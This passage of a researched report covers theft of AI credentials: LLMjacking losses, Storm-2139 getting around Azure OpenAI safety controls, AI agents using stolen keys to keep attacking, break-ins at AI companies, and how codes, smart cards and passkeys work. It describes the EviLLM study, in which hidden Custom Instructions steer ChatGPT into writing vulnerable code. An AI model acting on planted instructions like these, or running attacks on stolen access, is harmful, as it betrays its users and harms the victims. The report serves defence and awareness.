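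The same calculation suggests that the thieves and resellers gain much less than the victim loses. Customers who pay resellers a flat fee have no reason to limit their use, while the provider charges the victim for every token. Many of those customers would not have bought as much at full price.

Other known bills vary widely. Kirk mentions a software architect who owed $25,000 in April. Duggan describes a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. Attackers used its stolen key to run up about $600,000 in charges over three weeks, nearly $29,000 a day. Unit 42 also handled a loss of nearly $1 million. Kirk mentions a loss of the same size in similar words, so the two may be describing the same case.

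These examples don't show how much a typical victim loses. As Duggan points out, Google chose large cases and gave neither the number of victims nor their combined losses. Security companies also tend to hear about thefts serious enough that someone asked for help. A spending cap can limit the loss if the thief can't remove it. Without one, a small company could be in serious trouble, since Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

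### Misuse under the victim's name

A provider's records link each request to the credential's account. When criminals use stolen AI access to attack somebody else, investigators who follow those records reach the account's owner first. Kirk warns that this makes the true source much harder to find. The owner may have to explain activity they knew nothing about, and the provider may suspend the account in the meantime.

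In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a US federal court in Virginia over stolen keys for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleged that the group collected customers' exposed credentials, got around the service's safety controls and sold access with instructions for producing harmful content. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers of the group's tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

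Buyers in that case got a discount, and they could also make material that might have got their own accounts banned. The keys in the records belonged to Microsoft's paying customers.

Attackers also use stolen keys to run AI agents. An agent calls a model repeatedly as it works, which costs money and can leave a payment trail. On 13 November 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team reported on agents that stole keys from its decoy servers and then ran on those keys. The agents used ARTEX, a framework for carrying out attacks with AI. Heaton notes that keys stolen this way may never reach a reseller.

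This lets the attacker keep going at other people's expense, because an agent can use each key it finds to pay for the search for the next one. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers using AntiFox, apparently a modified version of ARTEX, to look for credentials and break into AWS accounts. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) link ARTEX and similar frameworks to a surge in cloud break-ins. They also say Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to use ARTEX to reach other companies through their software suppliers.

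*Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that attempted attacks on AI systems rose by about 800% in six months on MadPot, Amazon's network of decoys. One AI agent attempted a break-in in 12.7 minutes with almost no human help. Automated attackers can try many more targets than people can, so the number of victims may not have risen as much as the number of attempts. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that securing AI accounts would also protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

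### Private chats and connected files

The information a thief can read depends on which credential they have. With a copied session token, they can usually see saved conversations and uploaded files. If the owner has connected the chatbot to an email account or document store, the thief may also be able to search it through the chatbot.

An API key usually doesn't give access to anyone's chat history, but Auth0, which sells login software, warns that a key may be tied to a company's custom models, internal prompts or sensitive data. Exposed MCP servers carry a similar risk because they connect models to tools and data.

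Cloud credentials can expose much more than AI services. David reports that the attackers in Google's cases searched code, logs and databases for further credentials. A company that notices an unusual AI bill should therefore check what else the intruder could reach. Thieves who only read data may cause no unusual charges, so this theft is probably harder to notice than LLMjacking.

### Changed settings, changed answers

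A thief can also alter an account so that the model gives its owner worse answers. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary criminal could use this to put security flaws into a victim's software. Their imagined victim writes code with ChatGPT and doesn't check it closely.

The attack uses Custom Instructions, a ChatGPT setting where users describe how they want it to respond. ChatGPT adds this text to every prompt but doesn't display it in the conversation. A thief who gets into the account writes instructions that lead ChatGPT to produce flawed code. The victim asks ordinary questions and receives code that appears to work. When Ryu and colleagues checked in June 2025, anyone with access to the account could change the setting, and ChatGPT sent no alert, even if the change came from another continent.

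Ryu and colleagues also built a version of the attack that doesn't need a stolen login. A malicious browser extension leaves ChatGPT's answer unchanged on the screen but replaces the code when the victim copies it.

Researchers tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, for 13 classes of security flaw. It produced some of the flaws in response to ordinary requests and others when the instructions asked for them. It resisted a direct instruction to write code that would let outsiders tamper with a database, but the researchers found an indirect way to get the same result. They could also suppress or disguise some of its warnings.

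The researchers then asked 21 volunteers to complete two short programming tasks with ChatGPT while one of the attacks was running. Seven of the eight volunteers whose Custom Instructions had hidden additions submitted code with both planted flaws, as did 10 of the 13 with the malicious extension. Only two people reported anything odd. One submitted flawed code anyway, and the other submitted clean code but blamed the problem on text left over from an earlier participant.

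Programming expertise made little difference. People who had considered that answers might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws, but this could be chance, because the researchers tested several such factors in a small group.

No group did the tasks without an attack, so it is hard to say how many flaws the volunteers would have submitted anyway. GPT-4o resisted the database flaw, which suggests that the attack caused at least that one. Newer models may reject more of these instructions, but it would still be up to the company that runs the account to tell the owner that somebody had changed the settings.

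The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not that criminals are using it. Ryu and colleagues consider it realistic because criminals already trade stolen logins and distribute malicious extensions for other purposes. Changing the password and logging out every device would lock the thief out, but the hidden instructions would remain in effect until somebody deleted them from the settings.

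## What if the stolen credential belongs to an AI company?

An employee's login may open systems that hold data about every customer, unreleased models, and the code and weights behind them, whereas a customer's login opens only that customer's account. Contractors and suppliers often have some of this access too, because AI companies pay other firms to host machines, analyse web traffic and produce training data.

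Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while customers receive only its answers. An outsider can train another model to imitate those answers, but this takes a huge number of requests. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* mentions such campaigns against Google's models, some of which exceeded 100 million prompts.

Customers can't access some models, so a stolen customer credential wouldn't let a thief use them either. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

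AI companies also have know-how worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, examines the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An ordinary staff account may therefore be enough to steal some of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' defences, says a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about the company's technology.

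### From a stolen session to the weights

Suppose malware copies a session token from an engineer's laptop. The thief must still complete several steps to reach the model weights, and the company can block each one. The details vary between companies, but the general sequence is as follows.

1. The thief enters the engineer's account. Hardware-backed login, which requires a physical device to sign each login, stops a thief who has only phished a password. It does not stop one who copied the session token after the engineer logged in.
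2. The thief uses the session from another computer. The company can prevent this by accepting only computers that it manages. It can also stop unapproved programs from running on those computers, which might have kept the malware out in the first place.
3. The thief searches code, documents and messages for more credentials. The search turns up less if each account can open only what its owner needs, and if the credentials lying around expire within an hour or so.
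4. The thief requests access to the storage that holds the weights, or changes the code that runs on machines with access to them. A rule that a second person must approve can stop both.
5. The thief copies the weights out of the company's network. A cap on outgoing data slows the copying, perhaps for long enough that somebody notices.

The cap works because the file of weights is so large. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send that in about four and a half hours. A one-megabyte-per-second cap would stretch it to 23 days. If the thief's access also expired after eight hours, they would leave with less than 1.5% of the file, probably too little to be useful.

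A cap does much less to protect anything small. At one megabyte per second, an attacker could copy out a gigabyte of source code in 17 minutes and a key almost instantly. Protecting code and know-how therefore depends mostly on the earlier steps.

Approval by a second person is the only control on the list designed to guard against a dishonest employee as well as a stolen account, which matters if a company has hired someone under a false identity. It fails if one attacker can act as both people. The Hacker News reported that this happened in LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, when the attacker held two engineers' tokens. An approval is much harder to fake if the approver has to confirm it on a physical device.

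### How far intruders have got

The breach at Mixpanel in November 2025 exposed data about OpenAI's customers but did not reach OpenAI's own systems. Mixpanel analysed traffic on the website where developers manage their use of OpenAI's API. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), hackers got in with a phishing text message. They exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) rules out the theft of chats, passwords, API keys, session tokens and payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing, since the thieves could use the data to identify people with developer accounts and email them.

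In May 2026, a compromised version of TanStack, a widely used open-source library, infected two OpenAI employees' computers with malware. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware got into some of the internal code repositories that those employees could open and stole a small number of credentials, but no code. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used the credentials or reached customer data or the systems that run its products.

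The affected repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A thief with a working certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT, so OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun adding new settings to staff computers, including one that delays the installation of newly published packages. Those settings would have blocked the malware, but the two computers hadn't received them yet.

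A month or two later, a security startup called Hacktron got further into OpenAI's systems, although it meant no harm. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI's community forum through a flaw in its image software. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in that login system let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had used it, without those people doing anything more.

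One of them was an OpenAI employee whose Codex account had access to the company's main internal code repository. The researchers proposed one harmless change there and stopped, without reading the code or testing how much further they could go. Getting that far had taken them less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the researchers reported it. Plumb dates the forum break-in to 25 July, while Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, places the events in late June.

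Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The employee's account for OpenAI's own product gave access to them because the employee had connected Codex to the company's code. The researchers noted that people also connect these accounts to email and to Slack, a workplace messaging service. A security key might not have helped, because the takeover worked without the employee logging in again.

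Plumb points out that GitHub can require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect, but that this doesn't limit what an account can read. GitHub's permissions also apply to a whole repository, so a company that keeps nearly all its code in one repository can't use them to hide part of it from an account that needs the rest.

Outsiders have also used a restricted model through a contractor's access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a private online chat group was using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Hackers had stolen information about Anthropic's past practices from another company, Mercor, and the group used it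 to guess where to find the model.

*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Mercor supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor was a victim of the LiteLLM compromise in March. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that a criminal group claimed to have more than four terabytes of Mercor's data, though Mercor had not confirmed this. Meta suspended its work with the company. If Bloomberg is right, the theft that began with a security scanner also helped strangers find an unreleased model about a month after the compromise.

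Anthropic later described what is probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the supplier's system.

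The API key let its holders use the model, which is much less than having the weights. It still gave them more access than customers get, because the contractors' version ran without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology.

A break-in at one company can also give attackers access to the companies it supplies. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two breaches in October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the first, criminals took billing information and secrets belonging to a limited number of customers. In the second, they attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and used that access to take datasets and other AI-related data from the machines.

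Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to run some of the AI features in its workplace software. Its users were relying on the security of a cloud company three steps away that they had probably never heard of. Other suppliers also had breaches around the same time, which Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, connects to a wave of attacks in which hackers stole AI access tokens.

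None of these intruders is known to have taken a leading developer's weights, but other companies have lost models. In September 2026 Google reported several extortion cases from the second quarter in which attackers stole proprietary models, source code and prompts. SiliconANGLE reports that the victims were technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe. One group stole a model and drug research from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both. SecurityBrief adds that a company working on AI-generated media lost source code, prompts, scripts for its models and secrets.

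These thefts show that criminals already consider models worth stealing, at least for ransom, but not that anyone could do the same to a leading developer, whose models are probably much larger and better protected. Thieves can also steal the computing power they would need to run such a model. SiliconANGLE describes an attacker who used an exposed GitHub token in April to rent high-end AI processors at a victim's expense.

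### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion about protecting weights uses a scale from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacks the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
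| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and by insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. If only a few people can reach the weights, most stolen staff logins won't give an attacker access to them.

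*Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops, though this is likely to become rarer. Malware on one of those laptops could copy the weights without passing any of the later controls.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, but this is a commentator's estimate, and the FAR.AI speaker notes that companies' levels are not public. The estimate seems too high for everything except weights, since Hacktron, a small startup, reached OpenAI's internal code in three days. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights proposes a separate set of five levels for know-how and lists 44 ways to attack it.

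Nobody has shown that a company can reach level 5 and still work at a normal pace. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, is an attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for AI data centres while allowing for productivity and frequent updates.

### What developers commit to

Of the documents discussed here, Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards has the most specific list of controls. The list includes approval by two people, control over which software runs on staff computers, formal procedures for changing systems, and caps on outgoing data. These cover the last two steps of the path to the weights and part of the second. Hardware-backed login isn't among the main measures, although Anthropic may well use it. The safeguards are meant to protect weights from attackers who don't work for a state, so they give little assurance against attackers at RAND's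 levels 4 and 5.

Anthropic rewrote the wider policy in February 2026 and described it as a voluntary framework when announcing version 3.0. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Notes on the safety levels are now in a separate appendix.

The policy also sets no level of hacking skill at which a model's weights would require stronger protection, even though Mythos Preview was restricted because of its hacking ability. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that offensive hacking isn't one of the policy's four threat models, so it has no rating or threshold.

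OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, that employees need approval from more than one person to reach storage containing model weights, and that their permission expires after a set period. These are two of the most useful controls, but the post covers code, which is what Hacktron reached, in less detail than weights.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection in line with level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company chooses its own controls to meet each level, so outsiders can't tell from the level whether staff use security keys or how long their access lasts.

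### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read these documents but can't easily check whether every employee's computer has the right settings. OpenAI's customers only learned that two computers lacked those settings because OpenAI admitted it after the attack. A company could truthfully announce a control months before it covers all staff.

Anthropic's risk reports disclose somewhat more. The early 2026 report has an appendix on the security of model weights that lists notable controls, but another appendix is redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would also help attackers. One solution is to let an independent reviewer see the unredacted version. According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, has been able to request such reviews since April 2026 and must approve the reviewer.

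A reviewer also has to check the right systems. Anthropic now admits that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to rate models' answers. The Next Web reports that 133 million chats took place on them without the biological filters. According to the August commentary, the filtering gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It learned about the contractors' stolen API key from an outside tip, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed several weeks of misuse.

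Government standards may eventually give auditors firmer requirements to check. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but it isn't yet clear whether they will cover login security. If they do, auditors could check whether both staff and contractors with access to weights must use hardware-backed login.

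## How do codes, smart cards and security keys work?

Besides a password, services can require a second proof, such as hardware-backed login, a code from an app or text message, or an approval prompt on a phone. All of these stop a thief who has only the password, but they differ greatly in how well they protect a user who is tricked into logging in on a fake website.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* calls a login method phishing-resistant if it keeps valid proofs away from an impostor without relying on the user to notice anything wrong. A code that the user types can't meet this definition because nothing ties it to one login session, so an impostor can pass it on to the real website.

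### Codes from an app

An authenticator app typically shows a new six-digit code every 30 seconds. During setup, the website generates a secret key and usually displays it as a QR code, which the user scans with the app. The app and the website can then each calculate the current code from this shared secret. They don't need to communicate, so the app works on a phone with no signal.

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the standard calculation, which engineers also know as RFC 6238:

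T = ⌊(t − T₀) / X⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

Here t is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, T₀ is the starting point (normally zero) and X is the length of an interval (normally 30 seconds). The brackets mean rounding down, so T is the number of whole intervals that have passed since T₀. At noon UTC on 5 December 2026, T was 59,882,400. K is the shared secret. HMAC-SHA-1 is a keyed hash function. It turns K and T into 20 bytes that nobody can predict without K.

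Truncation shortens those 20 bytes to something a person can type:

1. The last four bits of the hash give a number from 0 to 15.
2. That number is a position in the hash. The app takes four bytes in a row, starting there.
3. It drops the first bit, which leaves a number between 0 and 2,147,483,647.
4. It keeps the last six digits. If the number is 1,357,872,921, the code is 872921.

The website does the same calculation and compares the results. Because people type slowly and clocks drift, it may also accept codes from neighbouring intervals. M'Raihi and colleagues describe a server that accepts the current code and the two before it, which allows for a delay of about 89 seconds. A longer allowance is more convenient but gives a thief more time to use a code. The server must reject any code that has already worked once.

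According to M'Raihi and colleagues, the best attack on the calculation itself is to guess. If the server accepts three codes at a time, a random guess has a three in a million chance of success. The probability that at least one of n guesses succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000003)ⁿ, or about 3n in a million while n is small.

NIST requires websites to disable the login method after 100 failed attempts in a row. An attacker's chance of guessing correctly within that limit is about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. Without a limit, an attacker making ten guesses a second would have a 50% chance of getting in after about six and a half hours.

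The limit is weaker than it looks, because NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the real user logs in. Someone who made 99 guesses between a user's daily logins would have roughly a 10% chance of success over a year. An attacker who had the passwords to 10,000 accounts and made 100 guesses at each would expect to get into about three. NIST lets organisations set a lower limit, and there is little reason to allow as many as 100 attempts on a valuable account.

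App codes are also vulnerable on the website's side, because the server must store each user's secret in a usable form to calculate the codes. A thief who copied those secrets could generate every user's codes. Smart cards and security keys avoid this problem because the server holds only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

### Text messages and push prompts

For a text-message code, the website picks a random number and sends it to the user's phone, and the user types it into the site. NIST requires the code to have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes. If only one code is valid at a time, 100 guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 10,000 chance of success. Requesting a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts.

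The bigger risk is that the code goes to whoever receives messages for that phone number. An attacker can sometimes persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's own SIM card, which is called SIM swapping. The victim's phone then loses service, and the attacker receives the next code. NIST therefore recommends that services check for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code.

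Sending codes over the phone network is the only login method that NIST currently classes as "restricted". An organisation may still use it, but must offer an alternative, warn users about the risk and plan for when NIST no longer accepts it.

NIST does not allow services to send login codes by email, although they may use email to confirm an address or help someone recover an account.

A push prompt appears in an app that the user has linked to the account. In the simplest version, the user taps a button to approve the login. An attacker who has the password can keep triggering prompts until the user approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts simple approval because of these "authentication fatigue" attacks.

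Number matching makes it harder to trick a user into approving an attacker's login. The login page shows a number, and the user must type it into the app. When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't know what to type. NIST doesn't accept letting the user choose from a short list instead, because a user guessing among three numbers would be right a third of the time.

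But number matching doesn't protect against a fake website. The attacker starts a login on the real site and copies its number onto the fake page. The victim expects to see a number, so they type it into the real app, which approves the attacker's login.

### Smart cards

A smart card has a chip that holds a private key and can sign messages with it. NIST's standard *Personal Identity Verification (PIV)* (FIPS 201-3) describes the card that US federal employees and contractors use. Every PIV card has at least two private keys, each with a matching certificate. A certificate is a file that contains the public key and identifies the card. A certificate authority, an organisation that the server trusts, signs this file.

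A login has the following steps, though their order can vary:

1. The user puts the card in a reader, and the computer sends the card's certificate to the server.
2. The server checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that it hasn't expired and that nobody has revoked it.
3. The server sends a random number, called a challenge. Dulude (2014), in slides on how PIV works, explains that this prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded answer.
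4. The user enters a PIN. The chip checks it and unlocks the private key.
5. The chip signs the challenge and returns the signature.
6. The server verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. A match shows that the certificate belongs to this card and isn't a copy on another device.

The PIN goes to the card and never to the server. It must have at least six digits, and the card blocks itself after ten wrong attempts in a row, or fewer if the agency chooses. A thief who found a card with a randomly chosen PIN would have a one-in-100,000 chance of unlocking it. Malware on the computer could record the PIN as the user typed it, but the attacker would still need the card.

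The card also has a key that works without a PIN, so a login with it shows only that the card is present. NIST's *PIV Cardholder Authentication* gives a network login with this key the lowest of three assurance levels and a login with the PIN-protected key the highest. A server that accepted the certificate for the key without a PIN, when it should have required the other, would let in anyone who had picked up the card.

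Smart cards are phishing-resistant because each signature is tied to one connection. In a web login, the chip signs the challenge together with the messages that set up the encrypted connection. If the user connects to a fake site, the signature is valid only for that connection, and the attacker can't use it on a separate connection to the real site. NIST calls this channel binding.

If an employee loses a card, the agency tells the certificate authority to revoke the card's certificates. The authority publishes lists of revoked certificates and runs a service that servers can use to check a single certificate. NIST requires both, and the service must be at least as up to date as the lists. One revocation therefore works for every system that checks, although a server relying on an old list could accept a lost card until it gets the next list.

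A PIV card is also evidence of its holder's identity. Agencies issue one only after verifying the person's identity and completing a background investigation, whereas anyone can buy a security key and register it under any name. An agency's login system can pass the result of a card login to other services, possibly including an AI provider, so that they do not need to read the card themselves.

### Registering a security key or passkey

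Security keys and passkeys apply the same idea without certificate authorities or official issuers. They follow FIDO2, a two-part set of standards. Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, covers the exchange between a website and a browser. The other part covers the exchange between the browser and the authenticator, which holds the private key. An authenticator can be a USB security key, a chip in a laptop or phone, or a piece of software.

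The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, completed the third version of WebAuthn on 25 August 2026. In doing so, the W3C formally approved passkey features that browsers had offered since 2024, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) describes how a user registers a key. Suppose an engineer is already logged in to example.com and wants to add one.

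1. The server sends the browser a random challenge, the account's details and the site ID, which here is "example.com". It also lists any keys the engineer has already registered, so that they don't register the same one twice.
2. The browser checks that the page may use this site ID. The ID must be the page's own domain or a parent of it, so a page at login.example.com may use "example.com".
3. The browser passes the request to the authenticator, which asks for the engineer's consent. The engineer touches the key, enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint.
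4. The authenticator creates a new key pair for this site only. It keeps the private key together with the site ID, and returns the public key and an identifier for the pair.
5. The browser sends these to the server, along with a record of the challenge and the address of the page that made the request.
6. The server checks the record and saves the public key in the engineer's account. *DefaultPasskeyHandler.cs*, a file in Microsoft's web software, shows the order of these checks. The server first confirms that this is a registration, then that the challenge is the one it sent, and then that the address is its own.

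The private key never goes to the website. Someone who stole the site's database would get public keys, which can only verify signatures. Each site gets a different key pair, so two sites can't compare keys to find out that they share a user.

The authenticator can also send an attestation, a signed statement about who made it and what it can do. A company that issues one approved model of security key can use attestations to reject all others. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* recommends attestations for federal staff but advises agencies not to turn away members of the public whose devices don't provide them. Many consumer products don't, and owners who were turned away might fall back on text-message codes, which are less secure.

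### Logging in with a security key or passkey

When the engineer returns to example.com, a similar exchange takes place.

1. The server sends a new challenge and the site ID. It may also list the identifiers of the engineer's keys. With a passkey stored on the device it doesn't have to, so the engineer doesn't need to type a username.
2. The browser checks the site ID against the page's address again. It writes down the challenge and that address, and passes a digest of them to the authenticator with the site ID.
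3. The authenticator looks for a private key that belongs to this site ID and asks the engineer to touch it or unlock it.
4. The authenticator signs the browser's digest together with a digest of the site ID and a set of flags. The flags record whether somebody touched the device and whether the device checked who it was.
5. The server finds the matching public key and verifies the signature, the challenge, the address and the flags. If everything is in order, it logs the engineer in.

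Yubico, which makes security keys, explains that the random challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature, and that tying the private key to the site's domain prevents phishing. Neither protects the session token the website issues after login.

Touching a key proves only that somebody is there. This check is called user presence in WebAuthn, and it makes it harder for malware to use a plugged-in key while the owner is away. User verification is a stronger check, in which the device asks for a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. The key then counts as two factors, so the website doesn't need a password. If the user verification flag is missing, NIST requires agencies to treat the key as a single factor and ask for another.

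Fingerprint or face data usually stays on the device. NIST prefers this because a central store would allow attacks on a larger scale. Its guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 and require an alternative, such as a PIN, for people who can't or won't use a biometric. The PIN must have at least four characters, preferably six, and the device must stop accepting it after ten wrong attempts. A thief therefore has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN.

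A user can also log in on a computer with a passkey on their phone. The computer shows a QR code, the phone scans it, and the two devices confirm over Bluetooth that they are near each other. Without the Bluetooth check, an attacker could display the code from their own computer on a fake website and get a distant victim to scan it. NIST allows a wireless range of up to 240 metres, the most it expects from Bluetooth, so the check stops remote attackers but not someone in the same building.

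### One fake site, two results

Suppose the engineer receives an email with a link to a copy of the example.com login page. The copy has a similar but different address. The attacker's server passes everything between the engineer and the real site, a technique called adversary-in-the-middle phishing. If the engineer uses an app code, the attack works:

1. The engineer types a password on the fake page, and the attacker's server enters it on the real one.
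2. The real site asks for a code, so the fake page asks for one too.
3. The engineer types the current code. The attacker's server submits it a second or two later.
4. The real site calculates the same code and accepts it. It sends a session token to the attacker, who is now logged in as the engineer.

Limiting each code to one use doesn't help, because the attacker submits it first. The 30-second interval doesn't help either, because the whole exchange is automatic. A text-message code would fail in the same way.

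The attack begins the same way if the engineer uses a security key:

1. The engineer types the password, and the attacker's server passes it on.
2. The real site sends a challenge and the site ID "example.com". The attacker's server forwards both to the fake page.
3. The fake page asks the engineer's browser for a signature for "example.com". The browser compares this with the address of the page it has loaded. They don't match, so the browser rejects the request, and the attack fails here. The security key never receives the challenge.

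If the attacker changed the site ID to match the fake page, the browser would pass the request to the security key, which has no key pair for that site and so couldn't produce a useful signature. If a faulty browser skipped the comparison, the signed data would still include the fake page's address, and the real site would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address without making the signature invalid.

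The login fails even if the engineer believes the page is genuine, because the outcome depends on the address the browser has loaded. Training people to recognise fake sites can't offer the same assurance, because a single mistake by a busy person is enough for the attack to succeed.

Malware in control of the engineer's browser could defeat this protection by giving the key a false address. An attacker who had fraudulently obtained a web certificate for example.com, and could redirect the engineer's traffic, could also pass the address check. NIST considers channel binding, the method smart cards use, more secure for this reason, but it counts both methods as phishing-resistant. Fraudulent certificates are much harder to get than lookalike addresses, so the difference probably matters only to organisations facing very capable attackers.

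The third version of WebAuthn also lets a company use one passkey on several of its own domains. The company publishes a list of those domains on its main site, and the browser checks the list when the address and site ID don't match. An attacker can't add a fake site to the list without first getting control of the real one. But if the company lets a listed domain's registration lapse, an attacker could register it, so the company needs to keep the list current.

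A security key fully protects an account against phishing only if the account doesn't also accept text-message or app codes. An attacker who can't get past the key may try to make the site offer one of those weaker methods.

### Device-bound and synced passkeys

The private key of a device-bound passkey can't leave the hardware that created it. Security keys and some chips built into laptops work this way. The private key of a synced passkey goes in encrypted form to the owner's cloud account, such as one with Apple or Google, and from there to the owner's other devices.

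Device-bound and synced passkeys resist phishing equally well because the browser and server make the same checks for both. They differ in how people lose them and how thieves might get them. Someone who loses the security key holding their only device-bound passkey is locked out, while someone with a synced passkey can sign in to their cloud account on a new phone and keep using it.

An attacker who takes over the cloud account, perhaps through a weak recovery process, may get the passkeys for every site the owner uses. Temoshok and colleagues require the cloud service to store the keys only in encrypted form and to protect access with MFA. They also recommend encrypting the keys with a secret that the user controls, so that a break-in at the cloud company would not be enough to expose them. A website usually can't tell how well a user's cloud account meets these conditions.

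Some services also let people share synced passkeys with family or colleagues. NIST points out that an employer can prevent this on devices it manages, but a public website can't. This is a reason to prefer device-bound keys for staff. It doesn't justify keeping customers on passwords, because passwords and codes are just as easy to share.

Unlike a smart card, a security key cannot be revoked from one central place. Each website stores a different public key for it, so someone who loses the key has to remove it from every account. But an employer that uses single sign-on has only one registration to cancel.

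NIST's older rules didn't provide for synced passkeys, which users can copy between devices. In April 2024, NIST published a supplement that set out how these passkeys could meet its middle assurance level, as Biometric Update's *NIST issues guidance to fit passkeys into digital identity recommendations* explains. Websites can identify them by a flag that shows whether a passkey is allowed to sync, and can refuse them where the risk is too high.

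W3C's consumer example uses synced passkeys, while its employee example uses device-bound ones. The employer mails each person a security key that already contains a passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately. An AI company could reasonably make the same distinction. Synced passkeys would be a large improvement for most customers, but staff who can access model weights should have keys that nobody can copy through a cloud account.

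### NIST's three assurance levels

NIST sorts login methods into three authenticator assurance levels (AALs) by how confident a service can be that the right person is logging in. Its 2025 guideline, SP 800-63B-4, defines the current levels. The table follows the summary in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*.

| Level | What the user must prove | Phishing resistance | Can the private key be copied? | When the user must log in again |
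|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | Not required | Yes | After 30 days |
| AAL2 | Two factors, such as a password and an app code, or a passkey unlocked with a fingerprint | The service must offer it | Yes | After 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity |
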